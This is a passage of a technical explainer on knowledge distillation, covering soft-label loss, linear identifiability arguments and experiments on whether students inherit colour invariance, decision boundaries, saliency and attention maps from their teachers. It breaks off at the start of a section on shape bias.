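# Which properties of a teacher model its students inherit through knowledge distillation

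## What is knowledge distillation, and how do we tell that a property was inherited?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher, on a set of inputs called the transfer set. Engineers mostly use it to compress models. A large network, or a group of networks whose predictions they average, is accurate but slow, and a small student can keep much of the accuracy with a fraction of the computation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

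A gain in accuracy doesn't show what else the student learned from the teacher. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, partly through an experiment on colour. They trained a teacher to name the objects in photographs while randomly changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to give the same answer whatever the colours. They then distilled it into a smaller network using photographs without these colour changes, so the student was never rewarded for ignoring colour and never received the teacher's answer to a recoloured picture. Finally, they tested whether the student's answers still stayed the same when the colours changed.

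Which properties a student inherits also matters to safety researchers. In iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a slow system that people trust (say, a person working with many copies of the current model) answers a set of queries, and a fast model learns to imitate it. Copies of the fast model then become part of the next slow system, and the cycle repeats. In each round, people have checked the fast model only on the queries they used. How far they should trust it beyond those queries depends on what else distillation transmits, including the model's goals.

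### From logits to a loss

An image classifier ends in one number per class, the logit, which can take any value and is higher the more the network favours that class. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which normally equals 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. The teacher's soft labels are the resulting probabilities over all classes, as opposed to its single chosen answer.

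The flattening matters because a good teacher is usually very confident, and much of what distinguishes one teacher from another is in the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, the ratio might be reversed. These ratios show which 2s resemble which other digits, but at temperature 1 they have almost no effect on training.

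Suppose a photograph of a cat, three possible classes, and the following invented logits for a teacher and a half-trained student.

| | Cat (true) | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's logits | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Student, T = 1 | 94.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Student, T = 4 | 56.9% | 16.3% | 26.9% |

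Both models answer "cat". They differ on the runner-up, since the student's is a truck. The standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, has one term for the true label and one for the teacher:

L = γ · H(y, q(1)) + α · T² · KL( p(T) ‖ q(T) )

Here p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and γ and α are weights that the experimenter chooses. H is the cross-entropy with the true label y, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Many papers use a cross-entropy in the second term too, but this trains the student identically because the two versions differ by a constant that does not depend on the student (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019, *Contrastive Representation Distillation*). The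 factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft labels, which shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

In the example, the true-label term is 0.055 before weighting, because the student's prediction for the cat is already nearly right. The teacher's term would be 0.053 at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it is 1.69, and the push on the truck logit is about fifteen times as strong. The true-label term can only lower the logits of both wrong classes, whereas the teacher's term lowers "truck" and raises "dog". Hinton and colleagues show that, in the limit of high temperature, the procedure amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits after subtracting each model's average logit. After training, the student runs at temperature 1 like any other network. Ojha and colleagues used a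 temperature of 4 and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the colour experiment.

### Other things a student can match

A student can be trained to match the activations of the teacher's intermediate layers. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained a middle layer of the student to predict a "hint", the activations of a middle layer of the teacher. The teacher's layer is usually wider, so they added a small module r, a regressor, that maps the student's features to the right size, and minimised ½‖f_teacher − r(f_student)‖². They did this as a first stage, before ordinary distillation with soft labels. Ojha and colleagues, who call the method Hint, instead add the same term to the true-label loss.

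Contrastive representation distillation (CRD) works on the features just before the logits. Tian and colleagues objected that the soft-label loss is a sum of separate terms, one per class, so it doesn't capture how the outputs depend on one another. Their loss pulls the student's features for an image towards the teacher's features for the same image and pushes them away from the teacher's features for other images. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sets of features, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Ojha and colleagues used 16,384 contrasting images at a time, drawn from other classes.

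A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The student can learn from the teacher's text, from its probabilities, or from both. Sequence distillation uses only the text. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large translation model translate its whole training set, then trained a small model on the output as if it were the reference translation. This gives the student only a small part of the teacher's probability distribution. On their German–English data, the translation the teacher selected held, on average, 1.3% of the probability that the teacher spread over all possible translations.

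Logit distillation applies soft labels at every position of a text, training the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities over the entire vocabulary. The text may come from the teacher, from people, or from a third model. This gives the student much more information per token, but it isn't possible for someone who can collect only the teacher's answers and not its probabilities.

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it wrote itself. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, address a mismatch in the two older methods, where the student trains on text from elsewhere but in use has to continue its own. An early mistake can lead it into contexts that training never covered, where it makes more mistakes. So they had the student write the text, and trained it on the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point.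 Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used a simpler variant. The teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose, and the loss adds up log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability) along the text. The student therefore never trains on text the teacher wrote. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the use of such methods as expanding across language-model training, so it matters in practice which properties students inherit through them.

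### What counts as evidence of inheritance

A student's resemblance to its teacher is weak evidence of inheritance by itself, because networks that learn the same task from the same data resemble each other anyway. In one teacher-student pair that Ojha and colleagues studied, the teacher and a student trained without it chose the same class for 75.6% of ordinary test photographs. Distillation raised this to 77.2%. The distilled student therefore has to be compared with an independent student that has the same architecture and is trained on the same images and true labels, but without a teacher. Only the difference between the two students can count as inheritance.

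Those figures are also a reason to test outside the transfer set. On familiar images, agreement has little room to grow, and any growth may only mean that both models have come closer to the right answer. The colour experiment recolours a copy of each of 50,000 validation images and measures how often a model assigns both versions to the same class. Neither student had trained on recoloured images, so the true labels did not directly teach them to classify both versions alike. The score measures consistency, not correctness, so one has to read it alongside the model's accuracy. A model that labelled every image "cat" would score 100%.

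Even so, a distilled student could beat an independent one for reasons unrelated to the teacher's handling of colour. Soft labels may make training more stable in general, and Ojha and colleagues trained their distilled students for 100 passes through the data but the independent ones for only 90. A control teacher addresses both problems. It has the same architecture as the first teacher and is distilled in the same way, but it lacks the property under study, here because it was trained without recolouring. With soft-label distillation, the student of the colour-trained teacher gained 10.8 percentage points in consistency over the independent student, while the student of the control teacher gained 2.7. The remaining 8 points can be attributed to the first teacher's colour training. A difference in general quality is an unlikely explanation, since both distilled students were about 71.0%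 accurate. The results are averages of only two training runs per setting, but the runs differed by far less than the gap between the two distilled students.

In a further check in the same work, the experimenters made soft labels without a teacher, by adding random noise to the true label and applying a softmax. A student trained on these became only marginally more consistent across colours, so soft labels alone do not produce the effect. In another check, they picked distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one and tested them on images altered to fool the teacher. These students still shared more of the teacher's errors than the independent student did. A student can therefore inherit properties from its teacher even when distillation does not make it more accurate.

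We can apply this standard to the earliest experiments. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on unshifted digits made 146 errors without distillation and 74 when distilled from the large one. They concluded that the soft labels had conveyed what the teacher learned from the shifts. That may well be right, but the teacher was also trained with dropout and weight constraints, which reduce overfitting, and the experiment included no teacher trained without shifts. The test digits were also unshifted. The result shows that the student generalised better, but gives little evidence about shifts in particular.

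In their next, cleaner experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student saw no examples of the digit. It still classified most of the 3s in the test set correctly, and after a single adjustment to its bias against that class, it got 98.6% of them right. They chose the size of the adjustment by looking at test performance, which inflates the figure somewhat. But a network trained only on true labels, with no 3s among them, could not have learned what a 3 looks like, so the student's information can only have come from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 on images of other digits.

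Some properties come from a model's architecture, so an experimenter cannot simply leave them out of a control teacher. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, instead compared several teachers and students in different combinations. The models had to predict whether the verb in an English sentence should be singular or plural. This task favours LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word through a limited memory, over Transformers, which process all the words in parallel. One student, a Transformer variant that applies the same layer repeatedly, scored 96.9% when trained alone, 96.1% with an ordinary Transformer as its teacher, and 97.5% with an LSTM. A general benefit of distillation could not explain both the fall and the rise. Accuracy is only a rough measure of how a model processes sentences, and a better teacher might help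 for other reasons, so Abnar and colleagues also compared how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy and how similar their internal representations were.

In sequence distillation of language models, the teacher writes the training text and is the only source of supervision, so a trait in the student could come from the content of the text or from something else about the teacher. Logit distillation can separate these sources because the teacher can score text it did not write. Askin and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and had it score answers written by a different model, or reference solutions to mathematics problems. In other runs, they kept the prompts fixed and changed the teacher.

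## Why should matching a teacher on some inputs fix what the student does on others?

In the colour experiment, the student matched its teacher only on photographs with ordinary colours, but it also became more consistent on recoloured ones. Ojha and colleagues start their explanation with the simplest kind of classifier, for which matching on a few inputs provably means matching on all of them.

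A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each of its m inputs by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get a score, z = w·x + b. The sign of the score decides the class. Suppose the teacher has two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and the transfer set contains the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The teacher's scores there are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. A linear student that reproduces all three scores must have the teacher's weights and bias. Its score at (0, 0) is its bias, which must be 0.5. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) adds the first weight, which must be 2, and moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) adds the second, which must be −1. The student therefore matches the teacher at every other point too, including (3, 4), where both score 2.5.

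In general, there are m weights and one bias to find, and each matched score gives one linear equation. So m + 1 points are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others. In two dimensions, this means the three points must not lie on one line.

Class labels constrain the student much less, because each one fixes only the sign of a score. A student with weights (0, −1) and bias 0.5 classifies all three transfer points correctly, but at (3, 4) its score is −3.5, which gives the wrong class. More labelled points would rule this student out, but infinitely many others would still fit any finite number of labels.

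Soft labels work as well as scores here. With two classes, the teacher's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a probability of 92.4% corresponds to a score of 2.5. In Ojha and colleagues' geometric version of the argument, the size of the score is proportional to the point's distance from the decision boundary, the line where the classifier switches class. Each soft label therefore defines a circle around a transfer point, and the student's boundary has to touch every circle. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved that gradient descent finds the teacher's weights in this setting if the student has no bias term and starts with all weights at zero.

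Some evidence from neural networks also favours scores over labels. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, distilled a small classifier of internet traffic from two equally accurate teachers, one an ensemble of five networks and the other a single wider network, and tested whether each student ranked traffic by unfamiliarity as its own teacher did. Compared with the rankings of a student trained without a teacher, the students' rankings shifted towards their own teacher's when they were trained on soft labels at temperature 4, but not when they were trained only on the teacher's top choice.

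They also didn't shift with soft labels at temperature 1. The linear argument doesn't predict this, since a soft label determines the score at any temperature. But the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1 were so close to 0 and 1 that training on them was almost the same as training on hard labels.

### What the transfer set does not probe

The proof needs transfer points that vary in every direction. In an example without a bias term, the teacher has weights (2, −1), the student starts at (0, 0.5), and the transfer points are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Although there are as many points as weights, the second input is zero at both points, so the second weight affects neither score. With a squared-error loss, each transfer point x moves the student's weights by a multiple of x, which here leaves the second weight unchanged, so gradient descent ends at (2, 0.5).

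| Point | Teacher's score | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the transfer set | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0), in the transfer set | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The student now matches its teacher perfectly on the transfer set but classifies (1, 3) differently. On both points outside the transfer set, it is further from the teacher than it was before training.

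Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give the general formula for linear models. If the student starts with weights w₀ and the teacher has weights w\*, training ends at w₀ + P(w\* − w₀), where P projects onto the directions that the transfer points span. The student learns the teacher's weights in those directions and keeps its own starting weights in all others. Its outputs on inputs outside the transfer set therefore depend on its starting weights. A stronger theorem applies to students that share their teacher's initialisation.

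The transfer set can also probe a direction too weakly for the student to learn the teacher's behavior along it. Adding the point (1, 0.01) to the transfer set would in principle determine the second weight. But the error in that weight would shrink roughly 70,000 times more slowly than the error in the first, and training would normally stop long before the second weight's error disappeared.

### A test on handwritten digits

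An experiment by Ojha and colleagues helps show whether real networks behave more like the successful example or the failing one. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits in three domains: the original grey images, the same digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of natural photographs. The students had the same architecture as the teacher but trained only on the grey originals.

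To compare decision boundaries, the experimenters used a method from *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022). The method takes three images and the plane that passes through them in the space of all possible images, so that points on the plane are mixtures of the three. Both models classify many points on this plane, and the similarity score is the share on which they agree. The scores below are averages over 50 such planes per domain.

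| | Independent student | Soft labels | Features (Hint) | Contrastive (CRD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, grey originals | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy, coloured backgrounds | 72.9% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy, photographic backgrounds | 56.1% | 67.9% | 64.1% | 60.4% |
| Boundary similarity, grey originals | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Boundary similarity, coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
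| Boundary similarity, photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

The four students are nearly indistinguishable on grey digits. On coloured digits, which none of them trained on, the distilled students are far more accurate and their boundaries are closer to the teacher's. Some of this similarity must come from accuracy alone, since two models that are usually right usually agree. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because on photographic backgrounds soft labels gave higher accuracy than feature matching but lower similarity to the teacher.

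The experiment had no control teacher trained only on grey digits, so the students' gains could come from what the teacher learned on the other domains or from a general benefit of distillation. It would be odd, though, for a general benefit to add 19 to 24 points on coloured digits (for soft labels and features) and nothing on grey ones.

Ojha and colleagues take the results as the neural-network counterpart of their linear argument. I think the analogy is looser than this suggests.

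In a grey image, the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal, so a linear student would learn only the sum of its three colour weights, as in the earlier failing example. A network must have some advantage that a linear model lacks, most likely that it uses the same internal features for grey and coloured digits. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher had learned features that work in all three domains, such as shape, and that the student learned them from the grey digits. The similarity scores fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

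### Students often fail to match even the transfer set

So far the student has always matched its teacher on the transfer set, but in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that with modern image networks it often doesn't. They considered two main explanations. The transfer set might contain too little information to determine the teacher's behaviour elsewhere, as in the two-weight example, or training might fail to find weights that match the teacher even on the transfer set.

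In the clearest experiment, teacher and student had the same small architecture, and the student trained only on the teacher's soft labels for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A perfect match was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. After 300 passes through the data, the student's predicted class matched the teacher's on only 79.0% of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on 83.3%. The experimenters then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With a teacher share of 25% or less, training still settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The poor match was therefore a failure of optimisation, since the same data and loss could produce a near-perfect copy from a better starting point. Starting from the teacher's initial, untrained weights did not help. Agreement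 on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights.

More transfer data doesn't fully solve the problem. When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images, the student agreed with its teacher more on the test set but less on the transfer set, because it had more to match. Their most important finding for inheritance was that students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

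Ojha and colleagues reply that agreement has more room to rise on unfamiliar images such as sketches, where one of their independent students agreed with the teacher only 34% of the time. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison between students, but it doesn't address the failure to match the teacher on the training images. A student that fails to match its teacher there can still inherit part of a property. In the colour experiment, soft labels closed only about half of the gap in consistency between the independent student and the teacher. The digit experiment may also have been an unusually easy case, since Stanton and colleagues themselves reached over 99% agreement with a small network on handwritten digits.

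How much a student can learn from its teacher also depends on whether the teacher's outputs differ from the labels. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares distilled students with independent ones, using over 4,000 trained models. One image teacher fitted its training labels almost perfectly. An independent student disagreed with it on 15.3% of test images and a distilled student on 15.1%, so distillation made almost no difference. When the teacher trained on randomly altered images, which it could not fit as closely, the independent student disagreed with it on 19.6% of test images and the distilled student on 13.6%.

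Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that higher temperatures reduced transfer, the opposite of Abbasi's result. The two results may not conflict, because the loss Mason-Williams and colleagues give omits the factor T², so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's term relative to the true labels.

### The same answers by a different mechanism

A student may match its teacher on every transfer input and still rely on different features. Suppose the first input measures an object's shape and the second its background. The teacher's weights are (2, 0), so the background doesn't affect its score. In the transfer set, the background value is always three times the shape value, as in (1, 3) and (2, 6). A student whose weights start at zero ends training with weights (0.2, 0.6). It reproduces the teacher's scores of 2 and 4, but 90% of each score comes from the background.

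*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in neural networks. It defines a feature as a model's mechanism if the model's answer stays the same when everything except that feature changes. Two models share mechanisms if the same changes leave their answers unaffected. The test therefore requires images in which the experimenter can alter each feature separately.

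Each image combined a photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing, and a box of random pixels. Three cues could indicate the class: the object in the photograph, the type of clothing, and the position of the box. The teacher's data and the student's data could each contain any combination of these cues, which gave 49 pairings. When the box was informative in both datasets, students trained on soft labels learned to use it almost perfectly and largely neglected the photograph. The teacher also showed this simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest cue available. If clothing and box position were correlated in the student's data, students could also learn the clothing cue from a teacher that had never used it, because they could use the clothing to reproduce answers the teacher had based on the box.

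In a second task, the teacher had learned a hard rule for classifying strings of bits, and an easy rule gave the same answer on some fraction of the student's examples. As that fraction grew, students took longer to learn the hard rule, but they failed to learn it only when the easy rule worked on every example. In that case, nothing in the teacher's answers showed which rule had produced them.

Jacobian matching, one of two further constraints on the student that Wu and colleagues tried, adds a penalty, ‖J_student(x) − J_teacher(x)‖², where J contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a linear score these derivatives are the weights, so matching them at a single transfer point would have given the student in the two-weight example its missing −1. In a network they describe only how the outputs respond to small changes around each training input, and the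 effects on the composite images were correspondingly subtle. Students learned less from cues that appeared only in their own data. Their outputs moved closer to the teacher's when both datasets contained the same cues, but further away when the cues differed. On the bit strings, Jacobian matching sped up learning of the hard rule, as long as some examples distinguished it from the easy one.

Contrastive training (CRD) brought the students' outputs closest to the teacher's overall and strongly suppressed the box cue when it was missing from either dataset. It also lowered accuracy by around 40%, although all runs stopped after a fixed number of passes and longer training might have reduced the drop. Wu and colleagues warn that these effects vary with the dataset and the type of data, so the results don't establish that either method generally preserves mechanisms.

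A more direct approach is to choose the mechanism in advance. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes training a student language model so that particular internal components work like the teacher's corresponding components. These students outperformed students distilled from outputs alone, and their internal mechanisms were aligned with the teacher's. But someone must first identify the relevant components in the teacher.

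## Do students look at the same parts of an image as their teachers?

A student that reproduces its teacher's answers by a different mechanism may be using a different part of the image, such as the water behind a duck instead of the duck. Researchers can check this with fairly little computation by using saliency maps, which mark the regions that contributed most to a model's score for a class. The network processes every pixel, but people often describe these regions as where it looks.

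### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that most of the experiments below use. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex (parts of objects, say) but the grid still corresponds to positions in the image. It has four steps:

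1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps Aᵏ and the logit y of the chosen class.
2. For every entry of every feature map, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, which is how fast the logit would rise if that entry rose slightly.
3. Average these gradients over all positions in a feature map. This gives one weight per feature map, αₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and replace negative totals with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

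Suppose the grid is 2 × 2 and there are two feature maps. One responds to ears, with a value of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5 for "cat". The other responds to grass, with a value of 6 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. Negative values are set to zero, so the final map is 2 at the top left and zero elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with a 14 × 14 grid, where each cell covers roughly 16 × 16 pixels of a standard image.

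One example gives some reason to trust such maps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a more direct test on an image of a cat and a dog. The test covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the score changes. The two methods picked out very similar regions.

But the last step adds up all the features at a position, so the map doesn't show which ones contributed. If we replace the ear detector with a fur detector that has a value of 1 and a weight of 2, the map stays the same. One network could therefore rely on an animal's shape and another on its texture, and their maps could still be identical. The map also leaves out evidence against the class. And because the gradients are averaged over the whole grid, a region can score highly even if the logit hardly depends on the feature there.

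Another objection, from *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024), is that Grad-CAM describes one model at a time and can't capture what a teacher passes to its student. Comparing the student with an independent one partly solves this problem, since it shows what the student's map would have been without the teacher.

### Similar maps from soft labels alone

Ojha and colleagues made this comparison on 5,000 random test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they computed the Grad-CAM map of the true class for the teacher, a distilled student and an independent student. They counted how often the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's than to the independent student's. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength.

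If distillation had no effect on the maps, the distilled student would win about 50% of the time. As a check, the experimenters ran the same comparison with two independent students that differed only in their random seeds, and the result was about 50%.

The experiments used two teacher-student pairs of convolutional networks, ResNet50 with ResNet18 and VGG19 with VGG11. In both pairs, students trained on soft labels or with contrastive training (CRD) won clearly more than half of the comparisons. Feature matching (Hint) also had a consistent but smaller effect. None of the three methods used saliency maps during training.

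Soft labels could have this effect because the teacher's confidence varies with what is visible. Suppose the teacher recognises cats mainly by their faces and the student mainly by their fur. Training uses random crops of each photograph, and some crops show plenty of fur but no face. On these crops, the teacher's probability for "cat" falls while the student's stays high, so the loss pushes the student's probability down. The true label can't make this correction because it is "cat" for every crop. Ojha and colleagues make a shorter version of this argument, saying that the teacher's confidence carries information about where its evidence is. They cite Grad-CAM examples in which a confident network and a less confident one highlight different regions.

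The experiment counted wins but ignored their size, so we don't know how far the maps moved. It also had no control teacher with unusual maps. Distillation made the students about one percentage point more accurate, and a more accurate student may be better at finding the object, which would bring its map closer to any good teacher's. Feature matching moved the maps least and also improved accuracy least, which makes this explanation harder to rule out.

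### Making the map a target

Experimenters can train a student directly to match its teacher's map. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained convolutional students to mimic their teachers' attention maps, a method they called attention transfer. These maps record the magnitude of a layer's activations at each position, regardless of class. *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* (2023) instead trains students to match class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

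Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, kept the soft labels and added a term for the map:

L = L_soft + λ · [1 − cos(E_teacher, E_student)]

Here L_soft is the usual soft-label loss, E is a model's saliency map for the class that the teacher predicts, and λ is a weight. The extra term is zero when the teacher's and student's maps have the same pattern. It depends only on the maps, so the two networks don't need matching layers.

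They distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18, either on all of ImageNet or on 50 images per class, about 4% of the data. The table gives each student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher on test images.

| Student trained on | Accuracy, 50 per class | Agreement, 50 per class | Accuracy, all data | Agreement, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only (independent) | 23.3% | 24.8% | 69.8% | 76.8% |
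| True labels and activation maps | 38.3% | 41.1% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| True labels and class activation maps | 32.2% | 34.5% | 70.9% | 78.7% |
| Soft labels | 49.8% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 81.2% |
| Soft labels and Grad-CAM maps | 54.9% | 61.7% | 71.8% | 81.6% |

Matching the teacher's Grad-CAM map helped considerably when images were scarce. With all the data, it added nothing to accuracy and 0.4 points to agreement, presumably because the soft labels on over a million images already constrained the student's answers about as well. A student trained to match activation maps without soft labels agreed with its teacher even less often than the independent student did, so training two networks towards similar maps evidently doesn't guarantee similar answers.

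A second experiment by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compares two contrasting teachers, so each serves as a control for the other. The comparison by Ojha and colleagues lacked this contrast. The experiment used B-cos networks, an architecture that provides its own saliency maps, and photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. One teacher was trained to keep its map inside the box, even if the map covered only part of the object, and the other was trained to make its map overlap with the whole box.

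| | Share of map inside box, "inside" teacher | Share of map inside box, "overlap" teacher | Overlap with box, "inside" teacher | Overlap with box, "overlap" teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 65.0 | 21.3 | 49.7 |
| Student, soft labels | 60.1 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| Student, soft labels and maps | 71.1 | 60.3 | 24.8 | 45.7 |

The teachers differ by 28.4 points in overlap, but their soft-label students differ by only 4.1. Students that also matched the maps differ by 20.9 points. The share inside the box shows a similar pattern, with a gap of 10.7 points between the teachers, 1.2 between the soft-label students and 10.8 between the map-matched students.

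Soft labels did have an effect, since an independent student scored only 50.0 for the share inside the box. But the improvement was nearly the same with either teacher, so it could come from distillation in general or from something the two teachers share, such as their training to concentrate on objects. Students that were not trained to match their teacher's maps picked up very little of what made those maps distinctive.

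Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used pictures of birds to test whether a student with a better map also relies on the right thing. In their training images, waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land. This pairing is a hard case for soft labels, like the earlier example in which shape and background always varied together. They used a teacher that had been guided to rely on the bird, then tested the students on images with the backgrounds swapped.

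Four students of different architectures, trained on soft labels, classified only 20.5% to 27.5% of the swapped images correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so they were mostly following the background. Matching the teacher's Grad-CAM maps raised their accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.8%, but they still followed the background more often than the bird. The teacher's rates of agreement with the students imply that it classified at most about 65% of these images correctly.

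### Attention maps in transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Attention moves information between tokens, while all other operations process each token separately. The network computes a query and a key from each token, and the matrix softmax(QKᵀ), called the attention map, determines how much information each token takes from every other.

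An attention map is part of a network's computation, unlike a Grad-CAM map, which summarises the computation afterwards, so an experimenter can transplant it into another network. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) transferred attention maps from a teacher that had learned to reconstruct partly hidden images. The student had the same architecture but random starting weights, and it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. In Attention Copy, the teacher processed every image alongside the student, which used the teacher's attention maps instead of computing its own. In Attention Distillation, the student computed its own maps, and an additional cross-entropy loss trained it to match them to the teacher's.

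The student reached 83.0% accuracy without a teacher, 85.1% with copied attention and 85.7% with distilled attention. Fine-tuning the teacher for classification, which reuses all its weights, also gave 85.7%. When Li and colleagues transferred attention from a network with random weights as a control, accuracy fell to 72.7% with copying and 76.3% with distillation, so the benefit depended on what the teacher had learned.

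The result doesn't hold for all transformers. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. Attention from seven families helped the student, but attention from the other four made it up to 5.1 points less accurate than training without a teacher. In a shorter training run with a smaller student, accuracy was 63.1% without a teacher, 75.1% with attention distilled from a model called DINO, and 61.7% with attention from its successor, DINOv2.

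Qin and colleagues traced the failures to differences in architecture. DINOv2 has a component called LayerScale, which the standard student lacks. Without it, the student matched the teacher's attention almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. When the researchers gave students the components they lacked, with random starting weights, attention transfer began to help in all four families. Adding the components to a student trained without a teacher reduced its accuracy, from 63.1% to 60.1% with DINOv2's.

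Qin and colleagues measured how well teachers' attention maps located labelled objects, but the scores did not reliably predict whether the maps helped students. DeiT, whose attention helped students, scored 51.6%, while DINOv2, whose attention harmed them, scored 69.8%. For a student of another teacher family, BEiTv2, adding the missing components made the transfer succeed but lowered the student's own localisation score from 68.2% to 51.6%.

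### The same map with different features

Attention Copy also allows a direct test of whether networks with the same attention maps must use the same features. The student uses the pre-trained teacher's exact attention maps and learns everything else from scratch. Li and colleagues compared its internal representations with those of the fine-tuned teacher using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. The student was about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned teacher as a network trained without a teacher. The same was true when attention was distilled instead of copied.

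CKA can miss some kinds of similarity, so they also averaged the predictions of the fine-tuned teacher and the student with distilled attention. The averaged predictions were 86.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for either model alone. Averaging two near-copies would have gained little, so the models must have made somewhat different mistakes. The models also differed on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, where the fine-tuned teacher scored 56.5% and the student 54.3%.

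So networks can share attention maps and still use different features, just as the ear and fur detectors can produce the same Grad-CAM map, though this doesn't mean they usually do. When Ojha and colleagues distilled a ResNet50 into a ResNet18 with soft labels, the student's internal representations also became more similar to the teacher's, as measured by CKA, and more so than with feature matching. For that pair, the more similar saliency maps probably reflect some shared features. When they used a transformer as the teacher for the same student, distillation made the student more accurate, but the representations remained dissimilar almost everywhere except at the output.

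## Do students inherit a preference for shape or texture, and make the same mistakes?

Saliency maps can't separate a reliance on shape from a reliance on texture. Researchers do this with cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They make them with neural style transfer, a method that repaints one picture in the texture of another. The network picks one of 16 everyday categories, and both "cat" and "elephant" count as correct. Its shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the outline:

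shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

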